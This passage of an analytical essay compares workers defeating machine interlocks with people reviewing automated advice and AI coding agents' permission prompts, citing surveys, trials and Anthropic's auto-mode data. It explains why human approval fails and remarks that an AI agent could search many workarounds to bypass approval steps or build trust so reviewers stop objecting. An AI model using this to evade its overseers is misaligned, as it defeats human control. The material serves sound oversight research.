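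Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no comparable percentage. The research behind its report *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974) was small, and HSE warns that it may not hold for British engineering as a whole. Operators in the study mostly defeated interlocks for setting up, proving (running a new program for the first time to check it), removing swarf and deburring (taking off sharp edges). Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded the practice as normal. HSE sorted the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. In the usual sense of these terms, believing the guard is unnecessary predisposes an operator to defeat the interlock, a spare actuator in a drawer enables the operator to do it, and finishing the job faster without a reprimand reinforces the behaviour.

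The German respondents named much the same tasks. In the later survey, 63% picked fault finding and fault clearing as the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52% picked setting up, and 51% picked repair.

### Counting what defeat saves

If people defeat guards for particular tasks, a designer can predict where it will happen. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, contains a procedure for doing so, and DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, builds on it. The designer lists every task people will have to do on the machine, including cleaning and fault finding, and checks whether the machine has a mode that permits each task with the safeguards working. If it doesn't, people will have to defeat the guard to do their jobs. Otherwise, the designer asks what they would still gain by defeating it, such as time, a better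 view or less effort. The guide prioritizes removing these gains over making defeat difficult and detecting it.

The table applies this to a lathe like the one above. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Task | Times per shift | Minutes each, guard working | Minutes each, guard defeated | Minutes saved per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the starting point | 6 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Polishing with emery cloth | 4 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
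| Clearing chips | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Finding a fault | 1 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | | | | 41 |

The last task uses the German data, in which clearing a fault with the guard working took 59% longer on average. That average comes from only 68 answers, and a few very high ones, up to 600%, pull it upwards. An extra 41 minutes a shift adds up to about 150 hours over a year of 220 shifts. In the cases DGUV examined, defeating the guard took 12 minutes on average, so on this lathe the operator would recover that time within the first shift.

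If the manufacturer hides the switch, gives it a coded actuator and fixes both with screws that nobody can undo, defeating it might take four hours instead of 12 minutes. An operator who gains 41 minutes per shift would recover that time in the sixth shift and still gain 41 minutes in every later one. DGUV likewise concluded from its cases that as long as people can run a machine only by getting round the guard, countermeasures will merely change how they do it. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* describes a worker in South Australia who became trapped in a computer-controlled machine and suffered broken ribs after somebody had overridden its interlock with a home-made metal key.

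Redesign reduces the time operators save by defeating the guard. The lathe could have a set-up mode that allows a useful speed with the door open while the operator holds down a button, another dead-man control. A conveyor could carry the chips away, a better display could locate faults, and a small hand-operated lathe could stand next to the machine for polishing. If defeating the guard then saves only three minutes a shift, an operator needs 80 shifts to recover the time spent defeating the four-hour switch, but four to recover the time spent on the original 12-minute switch. A stronger switch is therefore worth fitting, but mainly after the redesign.

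Detection also weakens the incentive to defeat an interlock. The machine's software can check that the door opens and closes when the work requires it, and an actuator left permanently in the switch fails that check. The operator then has to keep dealing with the check, so defeating the interlock takes effort every shift instead of only at the start.

Redesign has limits too. Polishing is the hardest task to make safe on the lathe, because the operator needs both hands for the emery board and can't also hold the button. Some machines have a special mode for observing the process, which legally switches off most of the safeguards when there is no other way to do the job. DGUV warns that without discipline among operators and supervisors, this soon becomes the only mode anyone uses. Operators then work without most of the safeguards, even though nobody has defeated them.

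*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of this kind of analysis in four companies. For each task, safety practitioners worked through a list of 72 possible incentives to get a rating of how likely people were to bypass the guard. Ratings for the same machine differed by task. On one conveyor, the likelihood was high for clearing jams but moderate for weekly cleaning. One company reported for all eight of its tasks that people could not do the work without removing the guard, which was one of the listed incentives.

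The practitioners found the tool useful but had trouble relating some of the incentives to the task at hand. The researchers also warned that ratings by safety staff alone would be subjective, because safety staff don't operate the machines. The trial collected ratings and opinions but did not measure whether people bypassed guards less often after a redesign, so the case for removing the incentive still rests more on the arithmetic and the surveys than on before-and-after comparisons.

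### Careless workers or badly designed tasks

The arithmetic assumes that operators defeat guards because doing so saves them something. The other explanation is that they are careless or don't understand the danger. DGUV's 2006 report contains evidence for both explanations.

People had defeated guards for automatic operation on 100 of the machines in the report, and 60 of these had no safe way to do the manual steps that the job required. They had defeated guards for other work, such as setting up, on 82 machines, 63 of which had no safe method. An overview chapter of the same report gives the share without a safe method as only 30 to 40%, apparently by comparing totals across the whole sample, so the exact proportion is uncertain. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the reason. The researchers suspected that stricter European rules, binding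 since 1995, had led manufacturers to enclose their machines and so encouraged people to defeat the guards, but newer machines may simply have been more common in the workshops.

Carelessness explains other findings better. On the remaining 40 machines in automatic operation, people defeated the guard although a safe method existed. When people had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of cases, although restoring it was usually quick. Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. DGUV's explanation is that operators learn from experience. After a thousand uneventful openings of the door, the danger no longer seems real to them, much as the warning horn stopped meaning danger to the drivers at Purley. Irwin Mitchell's *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards* describes a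 British prosecution that shows the danger is real. A working guard would have limited the machine to 50 revolutions per minute and kept it from throwing out pieces of metal.

The reasons operators gave may also be unreliable. Several said the guard on a machining centre blocked their view, but DGUV's engineers pointed out that coolant and flying chips block it whether the door is open or shut. Inspectors filled in many of the answers meant for operators. The 202 cases were ones that inspectors noticed or staff openly showed them, so hidden changes, such as those in software, are probably underrepresented.

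Task design explains better than carelessness why operators first defeat guards, since they do it for the jobs that the guards obstruct. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise traces most defeat to deficiencies in a machine's protective concept. Training can correct an operator's view of the danger, but it can't keep a tool from breaking at 50 revolutions per minute. Carelessness does more to explain why a guard stays defeated after the job is done.

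### Managers who benefit

The company also gains from those 41 minutes. In 83% of their answers about the 2006 cases, operators said that defeating the guard benefited the company. In about 60% they said that the company tolerated it, and in 14% that the company expected it. Manufacturers sometimes helped. In 19 cases their fitters had shown people how to defeat the guard, and in ten the machine arrived with the means to do it. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes how speed and tolerance together encourage defeat, since the operator finishes sooner and nobody objects.

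In DGUV's later survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 17% could clearly rule it out. Where superiors tolerated defeat, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. Defeated safeguards had led to an accident in 37% of the tolerant companies and 18% of the others. DGUV interprets this as a sign that managers have a huge influence. That is plausible, but widespread defeat could also explain why more managers know about it, since they have more chances to notice a defeated guard. Badly designed machines could also lead workers to defeat safeguards and superiors to tolerate it.

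Managers benefit from the extra output but aren't exposed to the cutter. The company does run a legal risk. In the 2014 emery-cloth case, the employer paid a £12,000 fine and £1,178 in costs. If an hour on the hypothetical lathe is worth £40, defeating its guard is worth about £6,000 a year, which would cover that penalty in a little over two years. Compensation and lost production would add to the bill, but most defeated guards never lead to a prosecution.

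Tolerating defeated guards also hides the design fault. As long as a defeated guard lets operators clear jams quickly, nobody complains to the person who bought the machine, so the buyer has nothing to raise with the manufacturer and the next machine arrives with the same fault. The operators of the trolleys with brakes that were tiring to use had also worked around a design problem on their own.

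### What carries over to other optimizers

The link between gain and pressure applies beyond machinists. The finance manager in the earlier example could save three hours a day by approving payments unread, far more than the lathe operator saves, so the pressure on that approval rule should be greater. The same task-by-task count could show a company which approvals its staff or software have the most incentive to bypass. The link also applies to firms, which may gain from a weak check even if no employee does.

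The effort of defeating a safeguard is less likely to deter a program than a worker. A worker tries a few things that are close at hand. Of 126 methods recorded in DGUV's cases, 92 involved the switch or its actuator and only four involved changing software. Four hours of awkward work may well put off a tired machinist, even when the benefit would outweigh the effort. A program that can try thousands of options has less reason to stop, and once it has found a workaround, it can repeat it with almost no effort.

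Workers also have a reason to leave the guard alone, because it protects their hands. Many defeat it anyway, which shows how strongly a small daily gain can motivate people. An AI agent that bypasses an approval step risks no injury, so it lacks that restraint. But its developers can try to change what it gains from bypassing people, while a machine builder can change what a worker gains from defeating the guard only by changing the machine.

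## Attention: what studies of automation bias found

Even if a machine's builder removes every reason to defeat a safeguard, a person may still give the signal without judging whether they should. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor machines since the 1940s, first with radar watch-keepers, later with simulated cockpits, and now with doctors who get advice from AI. In most of these experiments, the researchers know which advice is wrong, so unlike accident investigators, they can count how often people let an error through.

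### Two errors, and what resembles them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to miss what it fails to report. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, as when a finance manager pays a false invoice because the agent marked it as genuine. Failing to act because the aid raised no alarm is an error of omission, as when the manager overlooks a change of bank details because the agent didn't flag it.

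Complacency is a related problem, in which a person checks an automated task too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments up to then in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The decline of attention over a watch is a separate problem, because it occurs even when there is no automated aid to trust. A person watching a screen for something rare notices less of it as time passes.

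Justified trust is the hardest thing to tell apart from automation bias. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 70 cases out of 100 and an aid is right in 95. The physician does better by always following the aid, but will then make its five errors, some of which the physician would have avoided alone. An observer who looked only at those five cases would see automation bias, although ignoring the aid would have led to far more errors overall. Following wrong advice is a sign of bias mainly when the person had the means to see that it was wrong and didn't use them.

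### From watch-keeping to the cockpit

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He had volunteers look at a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped a double step, which the volunteers had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours.

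Lisanne Bainbridge relied on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that people still cite on human supervision of machines. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the double steps after two hours. But his dial produced a double step every two or three minutes on average, while a well-built plant may run for months without an event that needs the operator's attention.

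The paper's main irony is that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, including noticing when the automation fails. The operator then gets worse at that job, because manual skills fade without use and knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through running it. An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Engineers install the automatic system because it decides better than the operator, so the operator has no sound basis for overruling it, and Bainbridge called monitoring its decisions an impossible task.

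Bainbridge also doubted the usual remedies. Plants required operators to keep a log so that they would look at the instruments, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Making the automation fail more often, to keep operators alert, would destroy their trust in it. Simulator practice helps with known faults, but nobody can simulate unknown ones. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

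Bainbridge argued mostly from experience of process plants. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured the two errors directly. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight in which they had to watch several gauges, and half of them also had an aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. All the students knew that the gauges were completely reliable and the aid was not. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

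The participants were students doing something like a computer game, with nothing at stake. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Several later studies reduced the effect without removing it. Skitka and colleagues themselves found in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy.

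### Experts who receive wrong advice

Among recent studies of professionals, Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes their experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one was. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.

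Training in AI did not protect a group of physicians in Pakistan from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The group with the flawed recommendations named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was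 about 29 percentage points.

Neither study measured how the same people did on the same cases without advice. The drop therefore combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice, and only the harm from bad advice is automation bias. Studies with an unaided baseline find smaller effects. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

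Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments the experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. This is close to the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other medical fields. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since people don't always give the same estimate when they see the same image twice.

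The pathologists rarely adopted the AI's estimate outright. Researchers measure how much people rely on advice with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the answers, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the pathologist's own. Weighting the two this way is sensible if they are independent and about equally good, but it also pulls the pathologist's judgement towards the AI's estimate when that estimate is wrong.

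In one study, teachers' bias toward AI depended on whether a score was too harsh or too lenient. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with an incorrect score and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark under the AI label than under the human label. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, so the university's headline is broader than the result. Because the work and the harsh scores were the same under both labels, only the belief that a machine had done the marking could have made teachers correct less.

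*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers do better when an aid shows its evidence. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

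When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought that no source supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the results show how influence, in the sense used earlier, can work on people who are making an effort. These physicians read and weighed the sources, and doing so made them more likely to give up a right answer.

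Other kinds of explanation have done little better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, with or without visual explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review for medical educators, states that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check independently.

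### Why a reasonable reviewer approves

Some of this deference would occur even if people made the best possible use of what they know. Signal detection theory explains why by distinguishing between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong proposals from sound ones, and how much suspicion the person needs before objecting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied the theory to the oversight of AI in a 2024 paper that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites.

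Suppose each payment request gives the finance manager an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can write as a number. The numbers average 0 for sound requests and d′ (pronounced "d prime") for wrong ones. Both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The manager refuses any request whose number is above some threshold. When d′ is larger, the two groups overlap less, so the manager can approve fewer wrong requests and also refuse fewer sound ones. If only the threshold is lowered, the manager catches more wrong requests but also refuses more sound ones.

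If a fraction p of requests are wrong, and missing one is M times as bad as refusing a sound one, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(pM)]/d′. The table uses M = 50.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Wrong requests | Best threshold | Wrong requests caught | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.48 | 70% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 2.80 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
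| 2 | 1 in 500 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |

The manager has the same skill and pays the same attention in the first two rows, but errors are ten times rarer in the second. The catch rate falls from 70% to 4% because nearly every suspicion is now a false alarm. Better information helps much more than urging the manager to be careful would, and with d′ = 2 the manager catches 44% of the rare errors. An outsider would hardly notice the difference, since the manager who catches 4% approves 99.7% of all requests and the one who catches 44% approves 98.3%.

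The calculation also shows how incentives can affect a judgement even when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a missed error costs the company 500 times as much as a needless refusal, but the manager personally feels only a tenth of that loss. With d′ = 1 and one wrong request in 500, the best threshold for the company catches about 69% of errors, while the best one for the manager catches 4%.

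Experiments have found an effect in the same direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier studies which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constant high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. Under an approval rule, an AI system that is nearly always right therefore gives its reviewer good reason to stop objecting, which makes the reviewer less likely to challenge the rare harmful request. This can happen without the system intending it, although an attacker could build up a good record on purpose.

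Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, and the model leaves out fatigue and habit, which can lower d′ as well as raise the threshold. A driver who cancels a warning by reflex, for example, no longer forms an impression at all. The model is most useful as a baseline, since a catch rate below what it predicts suggests a problem with the person's attention, while a low catch rate alone does not.

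### Breast screening, and other cases where people did well

The largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening went well, even though human reviewers would be expected to do poorly in this setting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German programme look at hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer.

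*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI sent examinations with a high risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

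The rate of false alarms stayed the same, so the radiologists did not simply become readier to raise an alarm. The two percentages correspond to a d′ of about 2.8 without the AI and 3.0 with it. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the catch rate, not for d′.) *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists' workload also fell by 44.2%. Screening therefore improved with much less human reading, which is evidence against the view that a human reviewer inevitably becomes a rubber stamp beside a capable AI.

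Part of the gain may be earlier detection. About 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women were found at or between screenings with AI, compared with 6.8 without, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. The AI group's extra cancers must include some that would not yet have been found without AI, and a few of those might never have caused harm.

A more basic limit of the trial, as evidence about human involvement, is that it compared two complete ways of working. The AI determined how many radiologists read each image and marked areas for them to check, and no group used the AI alone. The totals could have been similar whether the radiologists added a great deal or agreed with every mark. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that this is a real possibility. The same review reports that AI as the only reader there found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with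 a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a high AI score went to a meeting of radiologists, so even that result involved people. Isolating the radiologists' contribution in the larger trial would require knowing how often they found a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk, and how often they rightly dismissed one of its marks.

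A trial in lung pathology comes closer to this. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases both with and without AI. Adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in only 12 of the 5,264 observations with AI, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. This is fairly close to the 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions*, although the two denominators differ. Harm was rare mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, and partly because pathologists usually weren't misled when it was.

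Officials can also use an algorithm without always following it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial that gave child-protection workers an algorithm's support in deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculated that worker and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This is the strongest evidence here that the person contributed something, though the comparison with full automation comes from a model, since the algorithm did not decide cases alone for any group of children.

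The evidence from soldiers is more ambiguous. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random. Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They also followed advice more readily when its source was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The researchers suggest that military education may explain this. A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

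### What separates the good results from the bad

Part of the contrast comes from how often researchers include errors in their experiments. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the later images, and doctors in the flawed group in Pakistan saw them in half of their cases. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong about 2% of the time. Frequent errors exaggerate the total harm an aid would do in practice. They also give participants more chances to grow suspicious, so the same experiments may understate how readily people would accept a single error after months of good advice.

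Feedback also differs between screening programmes and the mammogram experiment. A radiologist in a screening programme eventually learns from biopsies and later diagnoses which images showed cancer, and so can find out where the AI tends to fail. The radiologists in the experiment got ten correct suggestions in a row and then had to discover the change for themselves. Feedback plausibly matters a great deal, since Bainbridge's operators also learned only by seeing the effects of what they did. But none of these studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the size of its effect is unknown. Telling people about errors in advance seems to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with invented medical images that tested different ways of presenting the AI's fallibility. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted.

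Rosbach and colleagues put half of the images under a time limit. Pathologists did not abandon right answers for wrong AI advice more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger because they relied more heavily on the AI's number. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether haste increases reliance. Pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less, while those more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. A reviewer's certainty after seeing the advice is therefore a poor sign that the review was independent.

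The best-supported remedy is to have people form an opinion before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with Spanish volunteers who judged the guilt of defendants in a simulated process. Wrong AI support reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after. The volunteers were lay people, whereas officials would do the real task. The order may matter less among doctors. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but did not clearly beat the AI alone in either case.

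Forming an opinion first also fails to protect people from persuasive evidence for the wrong answer. The dermatology physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and its citations still misled them. The first opinion does give people something to compare the advice with, and a record of what they thought before seeing the advice. But forming it takes time, which gives a company a reason to drop the step.

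## Approval: how people answer an AI agent's permission prompts

Like the finance manager, the user of a coding agent approves or refuses requests, but the agent may make dozens or hundreds of them a day. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a program, and the agent works through it in steps by reading files, editing them and running shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A shell command can do almost anything the user could do at the same computer, from listing a folder's contents to erasing the folder. A permission prompt pauses the agent before such a step until the user allows or refuses it.

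Claude Code used to ask for permission by default, even before reading files outside the folder where it started (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user chooses otherwise, so the classifier answers the permission prompts instead of the user (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

### What the person sees

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line. Users can often tell little from the command about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

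*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects in which the agent proposes the same command to delete old build files and recompile the program. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In the other, it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what the command's "clean" step deletes. Even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell the two cases apart without opening that file.

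Wu and colleagues propose running the command in a sealed copy of the project first and judging what it did there. In tests with harm hidden inside the tools that a command called, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm under this method, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems, most of which judged only text. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, though with another company's model as its classifier. A language model read the reports of the commands' effects, so the tests didn't measure how much those reports would help a human reader.

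Users differ in how closely they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

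### One dangerous command among routine ones

In Anthropic's August 2026 data, users approved 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, a rejection rate thirteen times as high. Users evidently don't approve everything they see. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so the 39% figure is better evidence that they read plans than that they find dangers in them.

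To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

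Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses.

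The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Tiredness within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

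A better explanation may be that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk has a much stronger reason to refuse than a tester who wants to finish a paid task. In the previous section's signal-detection table, a reviewer with d′ = 2 caught 84% of errors when one request in 50 was wrong and a miss was 50 times as bad as a needless refusal. If a miss is only as bad as a needless refusal, the same reviewer using the best threshold catches only 17%.

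Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This gives a fairly precise average (about 12% to 16%, allowing for chance), but it can't show whether the same people would catch a second one after learning of the first. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused during the study, so it is hard to tell poor judgement from reluctance to refuse anything.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It published the study to support a new default, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The classifier targets destructive and irreversible actions, so it ought to do best on clearly dangerous commands.

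*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people did much better. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these. Two differences between the studies could help explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts used plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed.

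The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands when protecting their own work. The classifier's advantage over inattentive clicking is much harder to dismiss, since people would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands to match it. The study also makes it hard to argue that an approval requirement provides protection merely because someone was shown the dangerous command.

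### Sessions from real use

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The same was true of 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

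Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode has the higher rate of serious harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would involve serious harm, so auto mode would have the worse record despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

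Users also choose the mode to suit the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to checking every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, as Anthropic advises, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions because more of those sessions take place where a serious accident is possible. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't establish that the mode caused the difference.

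### Users who stop the questions

Many users had already reduced or removed the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission that approves matching shell commands in advance. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some standing permissions cover one harmless command, but others are broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent write and run a program that does almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the `python` one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule.

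Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed the prompts, a drastic step, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a fairly mild one. Users began 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, which is the clearest sign of how they feel about the rule.

The incentive to bypass the check is stronger than it was on the lathe. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 100 prompts a day would take 13 minutes. The machinists in DGUV's cases needed 12 minutes on average to defeat a guard. A user can click "don't ask again" in the time it takes to answer one prompt, and benefits the next time the same request comes up. The product itself offers the option, so the user needs no tools. This is defeat in the sense used earlier, because the agent gets approval without the person acting on the request, although here the person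 has openly arranged it.

Such settings can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, while 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. These figures count only reported problems, so they don't give an accident rate. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired.

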